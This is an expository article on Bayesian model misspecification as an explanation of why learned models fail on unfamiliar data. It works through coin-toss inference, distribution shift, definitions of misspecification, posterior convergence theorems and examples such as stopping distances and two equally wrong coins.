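# Bayesian model misspecification as an explanation of why learned models fail on data unlike their training data

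## Learning from data, and the argument from misspecification

In statistics and machine learning, a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Misspecification is one possible explanation of why neural networks and other models that learn from examples often predict well on new data that resemble their training data and badly on data that don't. They can assign high probabilities to these bad predictions. The explanation draws on Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data come in.

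### One coin

A coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads, and we want to know the probability of heads on the next toss. *Discrete Binary Distributions* (Tewari, 2025) uses this sequence to teach the basics of inference.

The true process is the unknown probability distribution that generates the tosses. The learner sees only four results and works with a model class, a set of distributions with one member for each setting of the parameters. For the coin there is one parameter, θ, the probability of heads, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Rossi's *Bayesian Coin Toss Inference* states the two assumptions behind this class, that heads has the same probability on every toss and that the tosses are independent. If the person tossing tended to alternate heads and tails, no value of θ would reproduce that pattern, and the class would be misspecified.

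The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that the model with that value assigns to the data. For three heads and a tail, in that order, it is θ³(1 − θ), which is largest at θ = 3/4, the observed fraction of heads. Choosing the value with the largest likelihood is called maximum likelihood. It can go badly wrong with little data. Tewari points out that after a single toss that lands heads, the maximum likelihood value is θ = 1, which describes a coin that never lands tails.

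A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what the learner believes before the first toss. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for coins, and their two settings work like imaginary earlier tosses. Beta(1, 1) is flat and stands for no earlier tosses, while Beta(3, 3) stands for two heads and two tails. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data. With a Beta prior, the calculation only adds the number of heads to the first setting and the number of tails to the second, so three heads and one tail turn Beta(3, 3) into Beta(6, 4).

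There are two common ways to predict from a posterior. One is to use the single value of θ with the highest posterior density, the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") estimate, which is 5/8 for Beta(6, 4). The other is to average the predictions from all values of θ, weighted by the posterior. This is the Bayesian model average, or posterior predictive, and here it gives 6/10. Averaging matters most when data are scarce. After one toss that lands heads, maximum likelihood predicts heads with certainty, but in Tewari's example the Bayesian average predicts heads with probability 2/3 under the flat prior and 4/7 under Beta(3, 3).

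As the number of tosses grows, the posterior narrows and the difference between the MAP estimate and the Bayesian average shrinks. With 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses and the Beta(3, 3) prior, the two agree to three decimal places.

One way to score a prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 3/4 for heads has a log loss of 0.29 if the coin lands heads and 1.39 if it lands tails. If the forecast for heads is 1, the loss is zero on heads and infinite on tails, so log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. The total log loss over the training data is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so maximizing the likelihood and minimizing the training log loss give the same parameters.

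Now suppose that the coin is in fact fair. A forecaster who says 1/2 loses 0.693 per toss on average, and no forecast can do better. A forecaster who says 3/4 loses 0.837. The difference, 0.144 per toss, is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of the forecast from the true process. For a true distribution q and a predicted distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = average under q of [log q(x) − log p(x)],

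the extra log loss per observation from predicting with p when q is true. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives the same gap for models that predict an output from an input and notes that it is never negative. If the model class contains the true process, some member has a divergence of zero. If it does not, every member pays something extra, and the one that pays least is the best-fitting member.

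### A neural network as a probabilistic model

A neural network is a function that turns an input x into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) treats a network with weights w as a conditional distribution P(y | x, w), which assigns a probability to each possible output y given the input x. In classification, where the task is to choose among fixed categories, the network outputs the probability of each category. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, it outputs the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The model class is the set of all these conditional distributions, one for each setting of the weights.

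People often train regression networks by minimising squared error without thinking about probability at all. They have made a probabilistic assumption anyway, as Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, shows in a short derivation. Let the observed number be the network's prediction plus noise, y = f(x) + ε, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed variance σ². Take the logarithm of the Gaussian density for each example and add up over n independent examples:

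log-likelihood = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

The first term does not involve the predictions, and the factor in front of the sum is constant, so the weights that maximise the likelihood are those that minimise the sum of squared errors. By the same reasoning, absolute error corresponds to Laplace noise, which has fatter tails than Gaussian noise, and cross-entropy (also called log loss), the usual loss for classification, corresponds to category probabilities.

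Berzal's general point is that choosing a loss function means choosing a distribution for the data. The model class therefore includes an assumption about noise as well as a family of curves, and either can be wrong. If the noise assumption is wrong, the central prediction can still be right, because the function with the lowest expected squared error is the average of y at each x, whatever the noise. But the error bars may still be wrong. With σ fixed, a single trained network gives every prediction the same spread, however unusual the input.

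The prior has an everyday counterpart too. Weight decay is a standard training technique that adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Blundell and colleagues identify it with a Gaussian prior on the weights. If that prior has mean zero and variance s², its logarithm is −(1/2s²) Σ wⱼ² plus a constant. Adding this to the log-likelihood, and multiplying through by −2σ² to clear the fractions, leaves the quantity to minimise:

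Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/s²) Σ wⱼ².

A narrow prior (small s) means strong weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches for the MAP estimate, though it may not reach that estimate on a large network.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, put it in a similar way. In their account, conventional training is a very crude form of Bayesian inference in which a single spike at the MAP estimate replaces the whole posterior. The uncrude version is the Bayesian model average,

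p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where D is the training data. It has the same form as the coin calculation, with weights in place of θ. Unlike the coin calculation, it is out of reach. Blundell and colleagues compare it to combining an uncountably infinite number of networks, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size. Researchers approximate it, for instance by training the same network several times from different random starting points and averaging the predictions. This is a deep ensemble, which Wilson and Izmailov regard as a good approximation to the Bayesian average.

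### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Everything so far concerns a single distribution over inputs and outputs. It factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes how outputs depend on inputs.

Fresh data from the same distribution are examples that the model has not seen, drawn in the same way as its training data. Developers usually measure performance on such data by setting aside part of what they collected. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats it as the default assumption in machine learning that a model will be used on data of this kind. For example, someone trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, installs it in a cat door, and expects the animals that come to the door to be like those in the pictures.

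Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data. The chapter describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease found mostly in older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. Its authors warned the company that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, since students differ from the patients in age, hormone levels, exercise, diet and drinking. Test samples from the same collection would have confirmed that accuracy. But the test was meant for older men, and the healthy and sick men among them would not have differed in those ways.

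In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that the ways in which an input is unusual may be irrelevant to the prediction, so such a change doesn't always matter.

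The relation itself can also change, which many authors call concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world news. The same article can be local news for a newspaper in one place and world news for a newspaper elsewhere.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alert system because it was raising spurious alarms. The pandemic had changed both the patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Real shifts therefore do not always fit a single type. Some taxonomies also include label shift, in which the frequency of outputs changes but the inputs typical of each output do not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the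 same.

No method can handle every possible shift. In the textbook chapter's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same. The pictures would not reveal the swap, and a classifier that was perfect the day before would now be wrong every time. A change in the relation between inputs and outputs can therefore make a model fail even if its model class included the exact process that generated the training data. Misspecification is most useful as an explanation under covariate shift, where that relation stays the same, so a model that had learned it for all inputs would still be right.

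The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift becomes unclear when the new inputs lie wholly outside the range of the old ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, is then ill-defined. If the training distribution contains no cartoons, it does not determine how cartoons should be labelled, so there is no earlier relation to compare their labels with. Calling such a case covariate shift assumes that the same relation holds for cartoons and for the training pictures.

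### The argument

The argument from misspecification has four premises:

1. The model class lacks the true process.
2. With more data, learning settles on the member of the class that fits best on the training distribution.
3. That member can be far wrong on other inputs.
4. Averaging over the posterior does not repair this.

Therefore predictions fail, often confidently, on unfamiliar data.

Suppose, for example, that someone fits a straight line to data from a short stretch of a gentle curve. More data determine the slope and intercept more exactly, and the line may approximate the curve very well over that stretch. Further along, the curve bends away from the line, but the posterior over slopes and intercepts has become so narrow that it gives almost no indication of the error.

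Wilson and Izmailov accept only part of this argument. They say that a class of straight lines has what they call truncated support, meaning that it cannot represent even a quadratic, and that its posterior contracts around a wrong solution. They also think the truth probably lies outside the class in ordinary problems. For example, they consider modelling monthly airline passenger numbers with a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial with terms up to the ten-thousandth power, and they expect all three to miss the real explanation. But they hold that the class of a modern network is large enough to contain many different explanations of the data, so it will often be good for the posterior to settle on one.

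The argument needs a separate premise about averaging because averaging is the obvious remedy for overconfidence. A classifier is overconfident when the probability it gives to its chosen category is higher than the share of such choices that are correct. Wilson and Izmailov attribute the overconfidence of neural networks to relying on a single setting of the weights. Many settings fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on other data, so an average over them should be less certain where they disagree.

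Bayesian averaging is open to objection as a remedy because, as its proponents themselves point out, it assumes that one member of the class is correct. It spreads its weight over several members only because limited data have not yet identified the correct one. With enough data, the average concentrates on one member even if none is correct. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, draws the stronger conclusion that Bayesian averaging is suboptimal for prediction when the class is misspecified, and applies it to any neural network that does not represent reality perfectly.

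The premises need different kinds of support. We can prove mathematically what learning converges to as data accumulate, and when averaging helps. Whether the class lacks the true process is an empirical question about a given network and its data. The best-fitting member can be far wrong, but that shows only that misspecification could cause a failure. To explain an actual failure, someone has to show that misspecification caused it, rather than a poor prior, too little data or a change in the input-output relation.

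The argument has a version for language models, which adapt their predictions to the prompt. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, start from the idea that this adaptation resembles Bayesian inference about what kind of text the prompt is. They state that such inference is the best strategy on prompts like the training text but generally suboptimal on out-of-distribution prompts, because of misspecification. *A Research Question*, an online note on the same problem, explains that this happens because, as the prompt grows longer, the posterior contracts to the one component of the training mixture closest in KL divergence to the prompt's source, even where a blend of components would predict better. The misspecification is different in this version, because the class may contain every process that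 produced the training text and still lack the one that produced the prompt.

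## What counts as misspecification

The argument assumes that the true process, P*, is not in the model class, whose members P_θ are indexed by a parameter θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls the class correctly specified if P_θ = P* for some θ, and misspecified otherwise. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, include data collection and processing in the true process, along with the phenomenon under study. For the startup's blood test, the true process therefore includes the decision to take healthy samples from students.

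When a model predicts an output from an input, P* and P_θ are conditional distributions, and the usual comparison averages over the training inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, define the divergence as

D(P* ‖ P_θ) = average over training inputs x of KL(P*(y | x) ‖ P_θ(y | x)).

A member with zero divergence matches the true process wherever training inputs occur, but may differ from it elsewhere. A class can therefore be well specified for one range of inputs and misspecified for a wider one. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to a light load, so a class of straight lines can be well specified for light loads. Heavy loads deform the spring, and no straight line fits both light and heavy loads.

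A Bayesian model can also exclude the truth through its prior. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior is uniform over values of θ from 0.6 to 1. The class of all coins contains θ = 1/2, but Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood there by a prior of zero, so the posterior at that value stays zero however many times the coin is tossed. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) therefore counts a model as misspecified if the class lacks the true process or the true parameter lies outside the prior's support.

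A value belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. The definition uses neighbourhoods because a continuous prior gives zero probability to each individual value. Under the flat prior, the probability that θ is exactly 1/2 is zero, but the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has probability 0.02.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) emphasises that what counts as a neighbourhood depends on how one measures distance between distributions. KL divergence is a common choice. Schwartz proved that if the prior gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the true process, the posterior converges to the truth, in a weak sense, as data accumulate.

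Whether the model class contains the true function and whether the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of that function are separate questions. For example, no polynomial equals the sine function, but polynomials can come arbitrarily close to it on a bounded interval, so a prior over polynomials of every degree can give weight to every neighbourhood of it. The neighbourhoods matter more for prediction, because a learner whose prior gives them weight can get ever closer to the true function with more data.

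### Closed, complete and open problems

In a 1994 textbook, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith divided modelling problems into three kinds. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, restate the division as follows:

- In an M-closed problem, the true model is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which.
- In an M-complete problem, the researcher has a model that she believes but works with simpler candidates, because they are easier to compute or to explain.
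- In an M-open problem, the true model is not among the candidates and the researcher cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

An engineer who fits a short formula to the output of a detailed airflow simulator has an M-complete problem if she trusts the simulator. Training a network to recognise cats is an M-open problem, because nobody can write down the correct probability of "cat" for every possible photograph.

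Usage of the term "M-open" varies. Kelly and colleagues call a problem M-open whenever the model class lacks the true process. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) attributes to Bernardo and Smith the view that M-open problems have a true model that cannot be specified, whereas *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) allows that there may be no true model. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) has a category called "M-completed", in which the researcher abandons the idea of a true model but still builds a reference model.

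In an M-complete problem, the engineer can compare her formula with the simulator at any input, including inputs far from those she used for fitting. In an M-open problem, only data can reveal the error, and the available test data usually come from the training distribution, so errors on unfamiliar data can go undetected.

### What can be wrong in a regression

Suppose a car travelling at v metres per second needs, on average, v + v²/14 metres to stop. This corresponds to one second of reaction time followed by braking at 7 metres per second squared. Someone measures stopping distances at speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second and fits a model to them.

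The mean function may be wrong. If the model is a straight line, the best fit stays within 0.3 metres of the true average over the measured range. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed outside that range, the line predicts 73 metres, but the true average is 94.

A model's noise distribution may be wrong even if its curve is right. Perhaps the car occasionally brakes on wet leaves and takes far longer to stop than Gaussian noise would predict. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, use heavy-tailed noise as their main example and note that a Gaussian model can't match it even with infinite data. One could also call the long stops outliers and blame the data. Jewson declines to attribute such a mismatch to either the model or the data, since an outlier may come from a component that the model left out.

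The observations may not be independent. If the 100 measurements come from ten cars, worn brakes on one car will lengthen all ten of its stops. A model that treats all 100 measurements as independent will produce error bars that are too narrow. To cover this case, the definition has to compare distributions over the whole data set, as *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) does. For the coin that alternates heads and tails, θ = 1/2 can give the right distribution for each toss taken alone but the wrong distribution for the sequence.

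Lastly, the prior may be wrong. Someone who has tested only racing tyres might centre a narrow prior for the braking rate on 9 when the true rate is 7. Enough data will correct this as long as the prior does not rule out 7. Jewson considers a wrong likelihood the bigger problem in models with a fixed number of parameters, because more data reduces the prior's influence but generally can't fix the likelihood.

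### Average error and worst-case error

How badly misspecified a class is depends on the yardstick. Let f* be the true mean function and f a candidate. Two common measures of the gap are

L2 error = √(average over training inputs of (f(x) − f*(x))²),

L∞ error = the largest value of |f(x) − f*(x)| over all inputs x.

Training by squared error uses the L2 measure. With Gaussian noise of known variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared L2 error divided by 2σ².

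A model with a small L2 error can still have large errors on inputs that are rare in training. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two functions. In a numerical version of their example, one function is wrong by 0.1 at every input, while the other is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Both have an average squared error of 0.01 in training. If all later inputs come from that 4%, the first function still has an average squared error of 0.01, but the second has 0.25.

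A small L∞ error rules this out because it limits the error at every input, and so under any distribution of inputs. Amortila and colleagues therefore consider it the natural measure for covariate shift. But someone has to decide what "all inputs" means, and training data can't show how large the error is for inputs they don't cover.

A class with a small L∞ error contains a good predictor, but training may not produce it. For example, some straight line stays within 3.6 metres of the true stopping distance at all speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second, but the line that fits best between 10 and 15 is off by 22 metres at 30. Amortila and colleagues study a similar effect, which they call misspecification amplification.

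### Similar faults with other causes

A trained model's divergence from the true process is the sum of the divergence of the best-fitting member of the model class and the extra expected log loss from ending up with some other member. Misspecification causes the first part. Kato and colleagues compare the two parts to bias and variance, and note that a larger class tends to reduce the first but makes the best member harder to find.

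Poor optimisation can leave a model far from the best member of its class. If the class includes the correct quadratic for stopping distance but training halts early, the fitted curve may look like a straight line. Longer training or a better algorithm would then help, but not if the class contained only straight lines.

An overfitted model fits chance features of its training sample. A polynomial of degree 20 can represent the correct quadratic exactly and still fit the noise in 25 measurements. Its error on new data from the same distribution is then well above its training error, and more training data will normally close the gap.

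Approximate inference is another source of error. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, list three assumptions behind the ordinary Bayesian posterior: a correct prior, a correct likelihood and unlimited computing power. If only the last fails, the error bars may be wrong because the software replaced the posterior with a simpler distribution, not because the model class is wrong.

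In a non-identifiable model, different parameter settings give exactly the same distribution. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. There is then no unique true parameter, but this does no harm to prediction. (Underspecification is different, because there the predictors agree on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere.)

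### Hard cases

By the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently wide neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Kato and colleagues give two reasons why this rarely eliminates misspecification in practice. The required width may grow exponentially, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. Only the first reason is about misspecification, since failure to find weights that exist is a failure of learning.

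Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, identify a form of misspecification that widening the network cannot remove. A wide enough classifier can come close to any true process because its output layer can represent any set of category probabilities, but a regression network trained on squared error always assumes Gaussian noise with a fixed spread. In their example, a car approaches a point where the lane splits, and human drivers steer either left or right. The network learns the average of the two and steers between the lanes. This average is the correct mean, but the predicted distribution around it is badly wrong.

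A Gaussian process is a prior placed directly on functions. It treats a function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with a kernel that sets how closely the values at different inputs are related. With the RBF kernel, every function drawn from the prior is smooth, so a curve with a sharp corner is never drawn. But on a bounded interval, the prior gives positive probability to functions that stay within any given distance of that curve, however small, across the whole interval. A mean function with a sharp corner therefore still passes the neighbourhood test. The standard version also assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance, which can be wrong, as it can for a network.

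Suppose now that the true process has a tiny but positive prior weight. A learner allows only two possibilities for a fair coin, θ = 3/4 and θ = 1/2, and gives the second a prior probability of one in a million. The log prior odds against the true value are about log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, and each toss reduces them by 0.144 on average, the KL divergence calculated earlier. The two hypotheses therefore become equally probable after about 96 tosses. With a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this would take about 1,600 tosses, and with a prior probability of zero, the true value would stay at zero however many tosses the learner saw.

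By the formal definition, only the prior of zero makes this model misspecified. With 50 tosses, however, a learner who started at one in a million will usually predict almost as badly as one who started at zero. Knoblauch and colleagues point out more generally that, for any fixed amount of data, a bad enough prior can make the posterior arbitrarily inappropriate, even if the likelihood is correct. They think the danger is greatest when there are many parameters relative to the data and no principled way to choose a prior, and that Bayesian neural networks have both problems. It makes sense to reserve the name "prior misspecification" for this case, because more data would correct it.

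The last case is a model that is right about the mean and wrong about the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen generated data whose true mean is zero everywhere. About half the points had inputs spread between −1 and 1 and noisy outputs, and the rest had input and output exactly 0. They fitted polynomials with a constant noise variance. The best fit is the flat line at zero, which matches the true mean exactly. Its noise variance is half that of the noisy points, so on data made up only of such points, its 95% intervals would be too narrow and contain only about 83% of them.

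Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner who assumes normal errors will still recover the regression function when the errors are not normal. But in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the Bayesian fit to 100 points strayed far from zero. When they fitted only the noisy points, for which the model is correct, the fit was good. So a wrong noise assumption can spoil the estimate of the mean even when the model class contains the true one, at least at moderate sample sizes.

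### If every model is wrong

Wilson and Izmailov state that every model is misspecified, and Kato and colleagues agree. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) adds that with a large enough sample, a significance test will reject any fixed model. But if every model is misspecified, so are the models that do well on unfamiliar data. The fact that a model is misspecified therefore can't explain why it fails where another succeeds, or why the same network is good at photographs and bad at cartoons.

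The usual reply is that the size and location of a model's error explain its failure. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) repeats the statistician George Box's advice that, since all models are wrong, a scientist should watch for what is "importantly wrong". A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) agrees with the philosopher Deborah Mayo that calling all models false is trivial. What matters is whether a violated assumption makes the model inadequate for the problem at hand. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) rejects dividing models into right and wrong and proposes an index of usefulness that depends on the model's bias and the variance of the outcome. For stopping distances, a bias of 0.3 metres would matter little if individual stops vary by several metres.

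This reply saves the explanation but changes what the explanation claims. In the stopping-distance example, the absence of the true process from the class explains almost nothing by itself. The best line's errors explain the failure and its size: the line is off by at most 0.3 metres in the measured range and by 22 metres at 30 metres per second. The explanation therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that the best-fitting member can be far wrong on other inputs, rather than on the first.

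The reply also requires measurements that are hard to get in M-open problems. A model's log loss on held-out data does not show how misspecified its class is, because some loss is unavoidable when outcomes are random, even for a perfect model of a fair coin. If a richer class achieves a lower expected loss, the difference is a lower bound on the first class's divergence from the truth. But there is no upper bound, and *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* notes that tests can show that a model is misspecified but never that it is well specified. Finding where the error lies is even harder because it requires data from the unfamiliar inputs, and without such data misspecification explains a failure only after it has happened.

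Wilson and Izmailov say that a network's capacity, roughly how much information it can absorb, can also be misspecified. A Gaussian process gains capacity automatically as data accumulate, but the designer of a neural network has to guess how much it needs. They note that most people now choose an off-the-shelf architecture without thinking much about its capacity. They therefore expect capacity to be especially misspecified, and they defend tempered posteriors on this basis. They also suspect that the prior of a Bayesian neural network puts too much weight on solutions unsuited to the data people typically use.

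A network with too little capacity is misspecified in the formal sense, because it can't represent the true process. Adding capacity usually brings the model class closer to the truth, but too much may spread the prior over too many alternatives. That is prior misspecification, and making the network larger could make it worse.

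## What learning converges to when the truth is outside the model

The second premise of the argument is that, as the amount of data grows, learning converges to the model in the class that best fits the training distribution. This is a theorem for models with a fixed number of parameters.

### Why the best-fitting member wins

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent observations from the true process, whose density is q, and let p_θ be the density of the member with parameter θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-likelihood,

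(1/n) Σ log p_θ(xᵢ).

By the law of large numbers, this approaches the average of log p_θ(x) under q as n grows. If we add and subtract log q(x), as Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) does, we get

average under q of log p_θ(x) = average under q of log q(x) − KL(q ‖ p_θ).

The first term on the right is the same for every θ, so the parameter with the highest log-likelihood in the long run is the one with the smallest KL divergence, even if that divergence is well above zero. The argument does not require q to be in the class. It is incomplete, however, because the law of large numbers applies to each θ separately, while maximum likelihood compares all of them at once. A rigorous version needs some regularity conditions and a unique best θ.

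The posterior moves in the same direction. For two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ [log p_θ₁(xᵢ) − log p_θ₂(xᵢ)].

Each term in the sum has an expected value of KL(q ‖ p_θ₂) − KL(q ‖ p_θ₁). If θ₁ is closer to the truth, the log-odds in its favour grow in proportion to n, while the prior odds stay fixed. Chance also moves the log-odds, but *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) points out that its effect grows only as √n. The linear growth therefore eventually dominates, unless the two divergences are equal.

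McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, reach the same result by another route. The posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

average under Q of (log loss of p_θ per observation) + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n.

The prior's term in the criterion fades as n grows, leaving a weighted average of the individual members' losses. This average is smallest when all the weight is on the member with the smallest loss, so the posterior collapses onto that member even when a blend would predict better. McLatchie and colleagues propose a posterior based on the blend's loss instead.

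### What the theorems require

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values he called the asymptotic carrier. In the standard case, these are the values with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. There may be several such values, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without requiring the model to be correct. He found that this happens under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes the Gaussian and the coin toss.

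In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) credited Peter Huber with very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the model is wrong. White built a unified theory around this limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted to estimate. He also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified. In a review of White's later monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that some forms of misspecification prevent the estimate from converging even to the best approximation.

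Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, described the shape of the whole posterior. For independent observations, their main conditions are roughly these:

- A single parameter value θ* has the smallest divergence from the truth, and that divergence is finite.
- The log-likelihood varies smoothly near θ*, and the divergence curves upwards in every direction from it.
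- The prior has a continuous, positive density around θ*.
- Enough data can distinguish θ* from values a fixed distance away. If the parameter set is closed and bounded, some continuity conditions on the likelihood are enough to ensure this.

The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kleijn and van der Vaart had already shown in 2006 that posteriors in infinite-dimensional models also concentrate near the points in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth. The rate depends on the size of the model class and on how much prior weight lies near those points.

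A neural network breaks at least one of the 2012 conditions because its best setting of weights is never unique, since swapping hidden units does not change its predictions. The Gaussian approximation cannot describe a posterior with many separate peaks, and the theorem does not specify how much data a network with millions of weights would need. Premise 2 is therefore secure for small, smooth models, but for large networks it is only a reasonable guide to what would happen with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

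Variational Bayes, a common method of approximate inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019) proves that this simpler distribution also centres on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence.

### Two wrong coins

*A Research Question* gives machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár's example of what happens when two members of a model fit equally well. The model allows only two coins, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but the real coin is fair.

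Suppose the learner initially gives the two coins equal probability. A head is twice as likely under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin, and each tail halves them. The log-odds move up or down by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every toss, and after n tosses they equal (number of heads − number of tails) × ln 2.

With a fair coin, that difference is a random walk with no drift. After 100 tosses its standard deviation is 10, and a lead of 10 means odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, for one of two coins that are equally wrong. Odds at least that strong turn up in 37% of runs of 100 tosses. Longer runs produce more extreme odds:

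| Tosses | Standard deviation of heads minus tails | Odds at a lead of that size | Chance that both coins keep at least 1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 10³ to 1 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ to 1 | 0.6% |

The coin that the learner favours can also change. If the learner favours one coin after n tosses, the chance that it favours the other after 2n tosses is about one in four, whether n is a hundred or a million. A learner that was certain of the 2/3 coin may later be just as certain of the 1/3 coin.

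Forecasting with either coin alone gives an expected log loss 0.059 nats per toss higher than a perfect forecast (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). An equal mixture of the two predicts heads with probability 1/2 and has no extra loss. The learner starts with this mixture, so its forecast is perfect before the first toss. Learning from the tosses then makes its forecasts worse, and after 100 tosses its expected extra loss on the next toss is about 0.046 nats.

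The same thing happens with continuous data. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), half the observations come from a Gaussian centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1. A learner who thinks they all come from the same Gaussian, but doesn't know which of the two it is, again starts with the correct forecast. As data arrive, its estimate of the centre swings between −1 and +1 and is rarely near the true average of zero.

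Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proves that when two false models are equally far from the truth, their probabilities go to 0 and 1, with either model equally likely to be the one that goes to 1. This holds even when each model covers a range of biases, as long as both ranges stay some distance from 1/2. Autzen thinks the probabilities should approach one half each, and argues that the result reveals an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference. But the odds are correct given the learner's assumption that one of the models is right. If one of the two coins really were the right one, a lead of ten heads would be strong evidence about which. The problem is the assumption itself, which updating doesn't test.

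If the real coin lands heads with probability 0.55, the 2/3 coin is closer to it, with a divergence of 0.029 nats against 0.099 for the 1/3 coin. The log-odds therefore move towards the 2/3 coin by an average of 0.069 per toss. After 100 tosses, heads are expected to outnumber tails by 10, but the 1/3 coin is still ahead in about 13% of runs. After 1,000 tosses the expected difference is 100, which gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of the 2/3 coin, and the 1/3 coin is ahead in fewer than one run in a thousand. From then on the learner predicts heads with probability 2/3, although heads still come up 55% of the time, and its expected excess log loss is 0.029 nats per toss. A mixture with 65% of its weight on the 2/3 coin would predict heads with probability 0.55 and have no expected excess loss.

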